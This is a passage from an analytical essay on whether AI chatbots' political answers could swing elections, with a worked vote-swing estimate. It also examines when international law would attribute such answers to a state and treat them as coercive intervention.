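British figures are somewhat higher, although they come from an earlier election. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 people about the 2024 general election. Up to 13% of eligible voters, and 32% of chatbot users, had used a chatbot to look for political information relevant to their choice. The British respondents reported what they had done, while the Dutch respondents said what they expected to do. Looking up information, such as a party's tax policy, is also a smaller step than asking for advice.

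*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of US adults used chatbots and 42% of those users searched for information with them, so roughly a fifth of adults used them to find information of any kind. Only a small proportion of American voters knowingly ask chatbots about politics and elections, according to de la Fuente and colleagues. But 60% of Americans read AI-written summaries above their search results, so many people may get political answers from a model without choosing to consult one.

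Records of real conversations also suggest modest political use. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) classified 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. Most of those users wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few stated an opinion. The people who allowed researchers to see their chats are not a random sample of voters. The 3.9% of conversations could also involve a much larger share of users, since one person may have hundreds of conversations a year.

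### A worked estimate

Multiplying three quantities gives a rough estimate of the votes an assistant moves:

$$\text{net swing} = c \times n \times s$$

Here c is the share of voters who consult an assistant about the election. The net lean, n, is the share of answers that favour one side minus the share that favour the other. The average shift per conversation, s, is in percentage points. The values below are for ordinary assistants that nobody has told to persuade.

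| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who consult (c) | 5% | 13% | 32% |
| Net lean of the answers (n) | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| Shift per conversation (s) | 0.5 points | 2 points | 4 points |
| **Net swing** | **0.00125 points** | **0.065 points** | **1.28 points** |
| Votes moved out of 20 million | 250 | 13,000 | 256,000 |

Every value rests on an assumption:

- **Voters who consult.** The low value is close to the Dutch figure for people aged 55 and over, and the middle one is the British figure. The high value assumes that every voter uses a chatbot and is as likely to ask about the election as British chatbot users were in 2024.
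- **Net lean.** In the Dutch audit, the assistants put the PVV first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. The low value treats these as opposite pushes, which leaves 5%. The middle value is roughly the PVV's excess over an even share among 15 parties. The high value assumes that every answer leans the same way, much as the models in the Biden experiment did.
- **Shift per conversation.** The low value takes the weakest effect that Potter and colleagues found, 1.5 points, and assumes that a third of it lasts until polling day. The middle value is a typical effect from the same experiment with no fading, as if everyone asked in the final days. The high value assumes that everyone who asks is undecided.

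The estimate also assumes that a one-point shift on a preference scale changes one vote per hundred people. This fits what Rand said about the *Nature* experiments, as reported in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. In Canada and Poland, opponents shifted by about 10 points, and about one participant in 10 reported a change in voting intention. In the United States, the larger shift was 3.9 points, and one in 25 reported a change.

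In Poland's presidential run-off in June 2025, some 20 million people voted and Karol Nawrocki won by only about 1.8 points. Each voter who switches sides narrows the margin by two votes, so about 180,000 switches would have reversed the result. The middle estimate is about a fourteenth of that. The high estimate would have been enough, but it depends on three unlikely assumptions all being true.

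The estimate is higher if someone tells the assistant to campaign. In Poland, a model told to do so moved opponents by about 10 points and supporters hardly at all, an average of about 5 points in an evenly divided electorate. If 13% of voters had one such conversation just before the vote, the swing would be 0.65 points, or 130,000 votes, which is ten times the middle estimate but still short of the 180,000 needed. Reaching 180,000 would require about 18% of voters to have the conversation just before the vote, or more than half if they had it a month earlier and two-thirds of the effect had faded.

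The Dutch election of October 2025 was closer, with the liberal party D66 finishing about 0.3 points ahead of the PVV. A swing of 0.065 points to the PVV would have closed roughly a quarter of that gap, or nearly half if all the votes had come from D66. The assistants in the Dutch audit rarely put D66 first. Its win doesn't rule out an effect from their answers, since it might otherwise have won by slightly more.

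### Why the real effect may be smaller or larger

Unlike real life, the experiments guarantee that the conversation takes place. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Its survey experiment with 5,267 people found a chatbot no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, a less favorable result for chatbots than those in the *Nature* study. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that study's estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, but that traditional methods currently reach large numbers more easily. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that people will choose to sit through long, fact-filled political arguments without being paid.

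Voters who do ask an assistant about politics also hear from parties, newspapers and relatives. Experiments usually compare people who discuss politics with an assistant to people who receive no political information, but a voter without an assistant would probably have searched the web, where the results may also be slanted. In trials with 2,858 people, Luettgau and colleagues found that chatbots and web searches increased political knowledge by about the same amount. The UK AI Security Institute adds that this held even when researchers told the chatbot to be more persuasive. An assistant's effect on an election should therefore be measured as its influence minus that of whatever it replaced. This difference could be close to zero or even negative.

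Suspicion also makes an assistant less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists and persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation gave some protection. A government that publicly accuses a foreign assistant of interference may therefore reduce that assistant's influence on voters.

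A change in preference may also not change how someone votes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and measured real actions, such as signing a petition with their own name and email address. The conversations did lead people to act, but the size of their effect on attitudes did not predict the size of their effect on behaviour. The assumption that one scale point equals one vote per hundred people is therefore less reliable than Rand's figures make it look.

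Other differences from the laboratory could make the effect larger. Someone who asks an assistant for advice trusts it at least a little and has no reason to expect persuasion. A person with no preference who asks "who should I vote for?" may follow the answer, and none of these experiments tested that. People can also return to the same assistant for months, whereas the experiments measured one or a few conversations. The Massachusetts result suggests that local elections and referendums leave more room for persuasion than a contest between two famous politicians.

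Multiplying averages can also understate the effect. The formula assumes that people who consult an assistant are typical voters, but young Dutch people are about three times as likely to ask one as those over 55, and people who ask may be unusually undecided. Five per cent of the electorate could then matter more than the table implies, especially if they live in a marginal constituency. The formula leaves out votes lost through bad practical information, such as a wrong registration deadline, which can stop people from voting without changing their minds.

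A swing of 0.065 percentage points would not be detectable in the election results. The margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people is about three points, roughly fifty times the swing, and there is no way to observe the same Polish election without chatbots for comparison. To prove an effect, a government would need the company's records of what the assistant told its voters, and even then it would have to estimate how many of them were persuaded.

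## Deciding whether a state is responsible for the answers

Even if a government proved that an assistant had changed votes, it would still have to connect the answers to another state, because the non-intervention rule binds only states. Lawyers make this connection using the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. International tribunals often apply the articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty.

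Under these Articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. An answer attributable to a state can therefore still be lawful. The state that complains normally has to prove attribution, and nationality is not enough to prove it. The Commission notes that international law could in theory hold a state responsible for the conduct of every person and company of its nationality, but avoids this because people and companies act on their own account. The fact that Gemini is an American assistant is therefore almost no evidence that the United States is responsible for its answers.

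To attribute the answers to a state, the complaining state doesn't have to prove how many votes they changed. A later United Nations edition of the Articles, which adds court decisions, includes the Commission's view that no general rule requires damage or an intention to harm. Some obligations do require one or the other, and whether coercion requires intent is part of the coercion test.

### Government bodies and companies with public powers

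Article 4 covers state organs. Whatever an organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state, whether the organ is a parliament, a court or a town council. If a foreign ministry ran its own chatbot for Hungarian voters, every answer would be that state's act, even if a junior official had written the instructions or had disobeyed orders in writing them. The government could not avoid responsibility by declaring the chatbot's operator independent, because a body that really works as an organ counts as one whatever national law calls it.

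Companies make the widely used assistants, so Article 4 rarely covers the assistants' answers, but it does cover what officials tell the companies. The Commission cites a 1988 trade dispute over Japanese semiconductors and concludes that even informal "guidance" to the private sector is clearly attributable to the state, whether or not it breaches any obligation. A lawyer therefore has to judge what the government told the developer separately from the assistant's answer to the voter.

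In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support for the contras, which it found to be unlawful intervention, but did not attribute everything the contras did to the United States. By the same reasoning, a government that paid a developer to favour one party abroad might breach the rule against intervention through the payment, even if no court attributed any of the assistant's answers to that government.

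Article 5 covers bodies that are not part of the state but have been given some governmental authority by law. The Commission's examples include private security firms that guard prisons and airlines that carry out immigration checks. The state is responsible for their conduct only when they use those powers. If a railway company has its own police, the state is responsible for the arrests they make but not for the company's ticket sales.

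An assistant that discusses parties with a voter is much closer to selling tickets. The Commission calls the exercise of public authority by non-state bodies a narrow category, and says the law must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of that authority. One could argue that a law requiring developers to filter political content gives them the state's power to censor, but a company that removes forbidden answers from its own product is obeying the law like any other business and gains no public power over anyone else.

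### Instructions, direction and control

Most serious arguments that a state is responsible for a private developer's conduct will depend on Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. It attributes the conduct of a person or group to a state if they act on its instructions, or under its direction or control. Kubo Mačák, a legal scholar who applies Article 8 to cyber operations, argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards. The Commission also says that any one of them is enough, provided it relates to the conduct the other state complains about.

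An instruction from the state is the simplest basis for holding it responsible. Suppose officials tell a developer to recommend one party to Hungarian voters, and the company adds a line to the assistant's hidden instructions. The answers that result from that line are the state's conduct, even though the company is private and recommending parties isn't a governmental activity.

Responsibility is harder to decide when the state's instructions were vaguer. A state that gives lawful instructions doesn't generally take on the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully, so the Commission would ask whether the unlawful part was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. For example, a government might ask a developer to have its assistant explain the government's trade policy favourably. The developer retrains the model, which then also steers voters away from foreign parties that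 oppose the policy. Nobody ordered the steering, but it isn't obviously separate from the task. No court has decided such a case, and the outcome might depend on whether the officials saw test results that showed the steering and carried on.

The Court set the leading standard for control in the Nicaragua case. The contras depended heavily on American support, but the Court held that even general control over them would not make the United States responsible for their acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras broke the law.

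In the *Tadić* case in 1999, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia chose a test looser than effective control. For an organised armed group, it required only "overall control", which means that the state helps plan and supervise the group's operations as well as paying for them. The International Court of Justice rejected that test for state responsibility in its 2007 ruling on genocide in Bosnia. In *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations* (2025), the legal scholar Florian Bayer reports steady criticism that effective control lets states hide behind private groups, but finds it is still the most widely accepted standard.

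For an assistant, effective control would probably mean that officials decided or approved the training, rating standards or instructions that shaped the political answers in question. The looser test would matter if officials sat in on planning the assistant's political behaviour in general but had no say over the answers in Hungary. A government that only funded the company or sold it cheap electricity would not be responsible under either test.

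Owning the company doesn't make a state responsible either. The tribunal that handled claims between Iran and the United States after the 1979 revolution didn't attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to Iran, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases it did attribute a company's conduct to Iran, where there was evidence that the state had used its ownership or control to get a particular result. A government with shares in an AI developer is therefore not responsible for the assistant's answers unless it uses its shares to influence them.

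Ordinary regulation usually fails these tests as well. A regulator sets limits, and the company decides what to do within them. The law may require a brewery to hold a licence, pay duty and print warnings, but the brewery still makes the beer. If regulation were enough, every government would be responsible for what its airlines, banks and newspapers did abroad, and little would remain of the principle that private conduct is not attributable to the state.

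### Adopting the answers afterwards

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for conduct after the fact if it "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own. The standard example is the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The Court did not treat the militants' initial attack as Iran's act, but it found that the occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved it and decided to continue it.

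A state does not adopt an assistant's answer merely by praising it. The International Law Commission requires the state to identify the conduct and make it its own, clearly and unequivocally. A minister who says that an assistant was right to warn Hungarians about Tisza has only approved of the answer. It would be different if the developer had found the skew and wanted to remove it, but the government ordered it to keep the skew until polling day. That order would resemble Iran's decision to keep the hostages, and it would also be an instruction under Article 8.

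### What governments control at AI developers

China regulates the content of generative AI most directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or undermines national unity. Providers whose services can shape public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

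These Chinese rules control what an AI assistant says, so they are stronger grounds for attributing its answers to the state than an ordinary business licence would be. But Article 2 limits them to services offered to the public in mainland China, and they don't include instructions about how people in Hungary or the Philippines should vote. A developer may offer the same model abroad to avoid the cost of a second version. In that case, Chinese censorship affects foreign users because of the company's choice.

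The argument for attribution is stronger when a rule leaves the company no choice. If the law allows only one answer about Taiwan's status, and officials require the developer to give it to foreigners as well, the regulation is nearly the same as an instruction. China would then be responsible for the answer about Taiwan. That wouldn't make China responsible for a recommendation to vote for a particular candidate in Manila, even if the candidate agreed with the answer. The audit in which DeepSeek's written reasoning mentioned avoiding China's domestic policies is limited as evidence in the same way, because a rule about how to discuss Xi Jinping isn't evidence of a rule about foreign political parties.

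The American order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites the concern that ideological biases built into models can distort their output. According to AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws, developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs. The order allows exceptions for national security systems and left the details to guidance that the White House budget office issued in December 2025.

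A developer that wants federal contracts may well adjust the model it sells to everybody, so the order could change what an assistant tells a voter in Warsaw. But the government doesn't control that answer, because it sets conditions as a customer and a developer can decline the contract. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". It also quotes Trump encouraging all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology. A president's encouragement carries weight, particularly with companies that need his government's goodwill, but they still decide what counts as Marxism and what to do about it.

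In 2026 the American government also began to influence which models reach the public. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework for the government to examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. By its terms, the order creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request.

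A government can control whether and when a model is released without controlling its answers. Approving a model for sale, for example, doesn't determine how it answers questions about Fidesz. A government that delays a model by a month does decide which assistant foreign voters can use that month, and the delay is plainly its own act. If it withdrew a popular assistant from one country just before an election to extract a concession, the withdrawal would have to be judged under the coercion test.

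Officials who can block a product worth billions are in a good position to ask for small changes to its political answers, and a company might make them without a written order. The legal question is whether officials asked for the changes. Dependence on the government alone wouldn't make a developer's conduct attributable to the United States, just as it didn't make the contras' conduct attributable. The case for attribution under Article 8 would be strong if officials made approval conditional on particular answers about a foreign election. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether they had, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

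### When the target state has agreed to the assistant

Some governments invite foreign developers in. Suppose a small country's education ministry commissions a version of a foreign assistant in the national language, and the assistant later favours one party. If accused of interference, the developer's home state might reply that the target state had consented.

Article 20 recognises consent as a defence, but only for the act that the state consented to. In the Commission's example, a state that lets foreign commercial aircraft cross its airspace has not consented to aircraft carrying troops. Similarly, a ministry's contract for homework help doesn't cover election advice. The contract is also with a company, whereas Article 20 concerns consent to another state's conduct. If the company's home state secretly directed the political answers, the ministry never agreed to that, and fraud can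 invalidate what it did agree to.

Consent must also be real and come from someone with the authority to give it. A state that lets its citizens use ChatGPT has not thereby consented to the United States directing ChatGPT's political answers, because the Commission does not allow consent to be presumed just because the state would have agreed if asked. Few constitutions would let an education ministry approve a foreign government's involvement in an election, though the ministry can probably approve a syllabus.

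The problem is harder when the government wants the help. A prime minister facing defeat might welcome a foreign assistant that praises the governing party. The non-intervention rule protects states, and the government normally speaks for the state, so its consent could defeat a later government's claim. The best reply is that the choice of government belongs to the people. The Commission accepts that states can't consent to breaches of the most fundamental rules, and it counts the right of self-determination among them. However, it is unsettled whether slanted election advice would breach that right.

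Sometimes the target government writes the political instructions itself. The answers may then count as its own conduct under Article 8, even though a foreign company's servers produce them. Voters may have a serious complaint under national law, but not one about foreign intervention.

### A duty to prevent harm by private companies

When a private company offers a skewed assistant, there is ordinarily no state instruction, no official in the planning meeting and no contract with a ministry, so no state is responsible for the assistant's answers. The target state therefore can't lawfully respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break international law but are allowed in response to another state's breach. If it does so anyway, it breaks international law itself.

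Bayer describes an election in which attribution failed. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after a little-known candidate gained support through a wave of coordinated, partly AI-generated posts on TikTok. Researchers saw signs of coordination, but the campaign's origin stayed unclear, and no state accepted responsibility.

He gets round the problem by asking what the home state failed to do. States sometimes have a duty to restrain private people. Under the Commission's commentary, for example, a host state isn't responsible for private individuals who storm an embassy, but is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy. The breach is then the state's own inaction, so nobody has to attribute the private conduct to it. But it is hard to find a rule that imposes such a duty for elections.

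Bayer finds no duty in the non-intervention rule for a state to stop private actors from interfering abroad. The nearest precedent is Ecuador's decision in 2016 to cut off Julian Assange's internet access at its London embassy, after WikiLeaks had published leaked emails during the American presidential campaign. Some read this as Ecuador believing that the rule required it to stop him. Others saw it as an ordinary political decision, and one government's decision couldn't by itself create customary international law.

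Human rights law is also hard to apply. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind", but it is disputed how far a state owes such duties to people abroad. Freedom of expression protects a great deal of false and misleading speech, so a duty to suppress bad political answers would quickly conflict with it.

Bayer finds more promise in the no-harm principle, under which a state must not knowingly let people use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The principle grew out of disputes over physical damage, including one over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States. But in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, over mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters, the Court stated the duty in general terms, without limiting it to physical harm. Some governments have since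 applied it to elections. Norway asks whether an activity obstructs inherently governmental functions, including elections, and Costa Rica holds that states must prevent electoral interference through cyberspace.

Applied to an assistant, the duty would have three main conditions:

- **Harm.** The answers must seriously affect a right of the target state, such as its right to run a free election.
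- **Territory.** The company or its computers must be within the home state's jurisdiction.
- **Knowledge.** The home state must know of the problem or have good reason to, for instance because the target state has notified it.

A home state that met all three conditions would only have to make a reasonable effort, not guarantee success. Several governments consider warning the affected state the minimum, and Estonia also includes technical cooperation.

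Gemini's answers in Hungary would satisfy the condition on territory, since Google is in California. The Hungarian government could satisfy the condition on knowledge by sending the test results to the US government. The claim would probably fail on harm, since nobody has shown that the advice damaged the election and Bayer concedes that the threshold for political harm is undefined.

A deeper difficulty is that the principle protects the *rights* of other states. A smelter's fumes damage property whoever owns the smelter, but no state has a comparable right to stop foreigners, including newspapers, from recommending parties to its voters. The natural solution is to apply the duty only to private conduct that would be unlawful if a state did it. The target state would still have to show that the answers were coercive, or meet whatever other test of intervention applies, so the duty of prevention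 would solve only the problem of attribution.

The duty could also backfire, because the surest way for a government to stop an assistant from misleading foreign voters is to supervise its political answers, and that control could make the state responsible for them. A home state would be wiser to warn the target state, require the developer to investigate and let outsiders inspect the results. Even this would take more willingness to regulate than the American order of 2025 expresses, though national law would be no excuse if the international duty existed. Bayer himself calls the principle's application to political harm nascent, and the UN experts' reports he relies on say only that states "should seek to" keep others from misusing their territory.

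### Defining foreign influence by its effects

In *Algorithmic Foreign Influence*, Angelo Toma (2025) proposes a category that applies "absent direct foreign intent" and doesn't require identifying a responsible state. It covers measurable effects of algorithmic systems that companies train, host or govern abroad, when these effects shape political discourse, suppress civic expression or change which languages and cultures are visible in another country.

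Toma's main example is Kenya's 2022 election. Before the vote, the Mozilla Foundation found more than 130 TikTok videos with hate speech and inflammatory political content, which had drawn over four million views. Mozilla found no evidence that anyone abroad had ordered them. TikTok's recommendation system, built to hold people's attention, promoted the videos. Toma argues that the effect on Kenyan politics resembled deliberate interference closely enough to be legally relevant.

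Toma proposes to hold the developers, hosts and companies that deploy the systems responsible for such effects, rather than the home state. The United States would create the legal category, perhaps by extending its foreign agent registration law. Companies would have to assess their systems' political effects across borders, and independent auditors would check for systematic distortion. States would also write a right of "informational sovereignty" into international agreements. Toma compares this approach with environmental law, which often makes a factory pay for pollution without proof that anyone meant to pollute.

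A duty to publish audits would clearly help in a case like the Dutch one, where the skew was harmful, probably unintended and not covered by current international law. Audits would reveal the skew without anyone having to accuse the United States or France of anything.

The main objection to Toma's definition is that it would cover almost any foreign medium. American films, the BBC World Service and international news agencies all shape what people in other countries say about politics, usually without a plan to interfere. Toma limits the category to algorithms, but a newspaper's website also uses them to choose its front page. His reason for acting, the effect on self-government, applies equally to a printed newspaper, so it is hard to explain why the use of software should matter if only effects count.

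The definition also gives a company little idea of how to comply. Toma's examples of influence include both systems that promote political content and OpenAI's models declining to produce it. An assistant influences the election if it names a party, but refusing to name one leaves the voter with whatever the search engine shows. Requiring a measurable effect doesn't settle which assistants the definition covers. Their likely effects are so small that a strict standard of proof would exclude nearly all of them, while a loose one would include them all.

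Toma could fairly answer that a broad category does less damage when it leads only to disclosure and audits. A company can publish an assessment of its effects in Kenya without anyone deciding that it has wronged Kenya. But that answer doesn't justify a right of informational sovereignty in international law. Toma wants that right to apply to platforms, not to individual speech. A government that disliked what a foreign assistant told voters about its own corruption would read the right differently, and could point out that the answers had affected the country's politics.

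## Applying the coercion test

The analysis from here on assumes that a state is responsible for an assistant's answers, for example because investigators found that officials had ordered the developer to favour a particular party. The complaining government must still show that the answers coerced its state. The International Court of Justice left coercion undefined, and governments still haven't agreed on what it means. *The principle of non-intervention in international law* (Mingashang, 2025) proposes that the International Law Commission study the non-intervention rule, because lawyers and state representatives recognise its spirit but remain deeply divided over its scope.

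### Two kinds of coercion

The legal scholar Marko Milanovic distinguishes two forms of coercion that lawyers often conflate. In one, coercion-as-extortion, a state demands something of another and threatens harm if it refuses. In 2017 Saudi Arabia and its allies made thirteen demands of Qatar, including that it close the Al Jazeera television network and reduce ties with Iran, and they disrupted its trade and banned its flights. Qatar still had a choice, but its neighbours had made refusal very harmful. It refused, and they eventually gave up.

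Coercion-as-control needs no demand or threat, because the intervening state takes control of the matter itself. If foreign hackers change the totals in an election computer, the country gets a government its voters didn't choose. The hackers haven't tried to persuade the country's leaders, who may not know about the attack. Support for rebels is similar, since it makes the government lose control of part of its own territory. The Court treated American support for the contras as intervention without looking for an ultimatum.

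Political answers almost never fit the extortion model. When Gemini recommended Fidesz to an invented Hungarian voter, nobody demanded anything of the Hungarian state or threatened it with harm. The voter could also have ignored the advice without penalty.

A government could still use an assistant to extort another country. Suppose officials in the home state tell a small country that the assistant will recommend the opposition until polling day unless the country drops a tax on foreign technology companies. The threat is arguably coercive even if each answer would be lawful by itself. Many national blackmail laws likewise cover threats to do something lawful. You may tell a woman that her husband is having an affair, and you may ask him for money, but you commit a crime if you demand money for keeping quiet.

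The home state might instead threaten to cut off the target state's access to the assistant. The American export controls of June 2026 showed that a government can make a developer withdraw a model. Whether the threat is coercive depends on how serious the threatened harm must be, and states disagree on this. On the narrowest view, only threats to use force or support rebels are coercive. A broader view includes threats of any harm that would breach the target state's legal rights, and Milanovic would also include lawful harm if it is severe enough.

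Losing access to a chatbot involves no force and probably breaches no treaty. The loss could be severe for a country whose hospitals and ministries depend on it, but most voters would switch to a rival product. Precedent also weighs against calling it intervention. When Nicaragua complained that the United States had suspended aid, cut its sugar quota and imposed a trade embargo, the Court replied in a single sentence that it could not regard these measures as a breach of the non-intervention rule.

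Governments that use sanctions have a reason to keep the threshold for coercion high. The rule forbids intervention "for any reason whatever", so a state can't defend coercive sanctions by pointing to a good cause and has to argue that they aren't coercive. Sanctions that only press a state to obey international law are easier to defend, because states aren't free to decide whether to obey it.

The usual complaint about an assistant concerns answers that arrive with no demand attached. It has to rest on coercion-as-control.

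### How governments define coercion

In *Prohibition of intervention*, the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects governments' views of the rule. Most of these governments had hacking in mind, but they usually describe coercion in general terms. New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) revised its position in *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025) but kept its 2020 definition of coercion.

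| Government | How it describes coercion | Does it require intent? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (2022) | "depriving a State of its freedom of control" | Does not say |
| Australia (2020) | means that "effectively deprive the State of the ability to control, decide upon or govern" | Does not say |
| New Zealand (2020 and 2025) | "an intention to deprive the target state of control" | Yes |
| Canada (2022) | effects that "deprive, compel, or impose an outcome" | The activity must "aim to interfere" |
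| Germany (2021) | the target's "will is manifestly bent by the foreign State's conduct" | Yes |

Every definition except Germany's describes a loss of control, at least in part. The British government added that conduct may be coercive even when nobody can name a specific act that the target state had to take or give up. This position makes sense only under the control model, since extortion always involves a particular demand. Germany's definition, which refers to bending the target state's will, sounds more like extortion, but the German examples include disabling election technology, which an attacker can do without demanding anything.

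Statements since 2024 have not brought governments much closer to agreeing on what coercion means. In 2024, the African Union described it as a policy "designed to impose restraints on the will of a foreign State", and said that it need not remove the state's freedom of choice completely. The same year, Austria kept to the older idea that coercion means forcing a state to change its behaviour. The Czech Republic defined coercion in terms of control, as a state's intent to deprive another, directly or indirectly, of its ability to govern its own affairs.

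Thailand went furthest. *Thailand's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) accepts that coercion may arise "even without an explicit demand, demonstrable motive, or intention to compel", and focuses mainly on the practical effects and their severity. When the ministry announced the position, it counted 32 countries, along with the African Union and the European Union, that had published such a position. Most states have therefore not given a detailed view, so the published positions are a weak basis for a rule of customary law.

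### Intent, knowledge, failure and severity

Whether coercion requires intent matters a great deal in cases about control but little in cases of extortion, because ultimatums are deliberate. Suppose a state plants malware in a rival's military network, and the malware spreads to the election commission and disrupts the vote. Under the German and New Zealand definitions, the disruption would probably not be intervention, because the attacker didn't intend it. Under Thailand's, it might well be. In 2023, Costa Rica said that any one of intention, coercive methods or coercive effects is enough.

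The disagreement could decide a case about an assistant. The officials in the earlier example asked only for a favourable account of their trade policy, but the model they got also steered foreign voters. That steering is not intervention if coercion requires intent, however many votes it changes, but it might be if effects are enough.

Intent here means that officials wanted to take control of the matter away from the other state. The complaining government wouldn't have to prove the officials' motive for wanting that control. In the Nicaragua case, the Court found intervention without first finding that the United States itself aimed to overthrow the Nicaraguan government.

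New Zealand allows intent to be inferred from an operation's effects. This works fairly well for hacking, since vote totals rarely change in one candidate's favour by accident, but badly for language models, whose answers can be skewed without anyone planning it. The complaining government would need the order to skew the answers, or evidence that officials noticed the skew and insisted on keeping it.

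Milanovic considers the law unsettled on whether coercion requires intent, but favours requiring it. The case for this is strong because, without that requirement, factory smoke that drifts over a border and forces the neighbouring government to change its environmental plans could count as coercion. Thailand's emphasis on severity would exclude minor accidents of this kind but not major ones.

An operation can probably be coercive even if the target state doesn't know about it. Extortion works only if the state knows of the threat, but vote tampering works best when nobody notices it, and a rule that excused the most successful operations would be perverse. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of international law and cyber operations sponsored by the same NATO-affiliated centre, reports that most of its experts also rejected a knowledge requirement. A secret order to a developer that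 met the other conditions could therefore be coercive years before the target state learned of it.

Failed attempts at coercion probably count as well. *On Coercion in International Law* (Helal 2019) cites the ultimatums that Austria-Hungary gave Serbia in 1914, Britain and France gave Egypt in 1956, and the Soviet Union gave the Western powers over Berlin in 1958. The recipients rejected all three, but the ultimatums were still attempts to coerce them. Caroline Krass, speaking as general counsel of the US Department of Defense, argued that if only successful coercion counted, a state with good defences would lose its right to complain about attacks on it.

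The African Union agrees that an unsuccessful attempt is unlawful. It is less clear whether some other governments do. New Zealand makes "significant effects" a requirement separate from coercion, and one of Germany's election examples covers activities that "aim at and result in" a substantial disturbance of the political system.

If attempts count, the complaining government doesn't have to prove how many votes the assistant changed, which it probably couldn't do. It still has to show that the operation would have taken control away from the state if it had worked. Suppose a developer deletes an official's hidden instruction before any voter opens the app. If the instruction could only have persuaded people, the failed attempt is no more coercive than successful persuasion would have been.

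Governments also differ on how severe an operation must be to count as coercion. Germany and Ireland ask whether a cyber operation is comparable in scale and effect to coercion by other means. Denmark asks whether the other state designed the operation to have a decisive impact on the outcome. Helal rejects any test based on impact, because causes are hard to prove in international relations and because, under such a test, even slight, lawful pressure would become coercive whenever it worked. He looks instead at which instruments a state uses and whether it combines them with unlawful ones in a single plan.

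His criticism has some merit for elections. No government has said what share of votes would be enough, and even the small swing estimated for an ordinary assistant could decide a very close race. If severity depended on who won, the same order would be lawful in a landslide and unlawful in a near tie, and the officials who gave it couldn't have known which to expect. It would be fairer to ask how many voters the operation was likely to reach and what it deprived them of.

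### From altering votes to persuading voters

Governments agree most readily about tampering. Australia, Britain, Denmark and New Zealand all give the manipulation of votes or election systems as an example of intervention, and Canada's example is an attack that disables an election commission days before the vote. Foreign hackers who switch 100,000 ballots override what the voters decided. A foreign assistant that persuades 100,000 people to switch parties may produce the same result, but those people still vote as they intended.

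Lipovský tries to close the gap between these cases. He considers online campaigns in which one state aims false or misleading information at another state's voters. He first addresses the objection that coercion has to act on the will of a state, whereas these campaigns act on private people. A state that bullies one foreign citizen may violate that person's human rights, but it doesn't necessarily coerce the citizen's country. Lipovský replies that voters are different because democratic states fill their offices through elections, so a campaign that changes enough votes changes the state's own decision about who will represent it.

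The Court's refusal to treat American economic pressure on Nicaragua as intervention is an obstacle to this reply, because it could mean that pressure without force must act on the state directly to count as intervention. Lipovský thinks this reads too much into one sentence that the Court did not explain. The 1970 Declaration expressly mentions economic measures as a possible means of coercion. States may have resisted calling embargoes coercive because they want to choose their trading partners freely, which has little to do with elections. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts also accepted that the causal link between an act and its effect on the state can be indirect.

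He concludes that current law doesn't rule out treating a campaign aimed at voters as coercion of the state, as long as the link between the campaign and a possible change of result is close enough. But he concedes that this is largely theoretical, because states haven't confirmed it through their actions or statements. He recommends that they state explicitly that the link may be indirect, that scale and reach matter more than the method, and that campaigns aimed at voters can be coercive. He also wants them to hold other states responsible for such campaigns in actual disputes.

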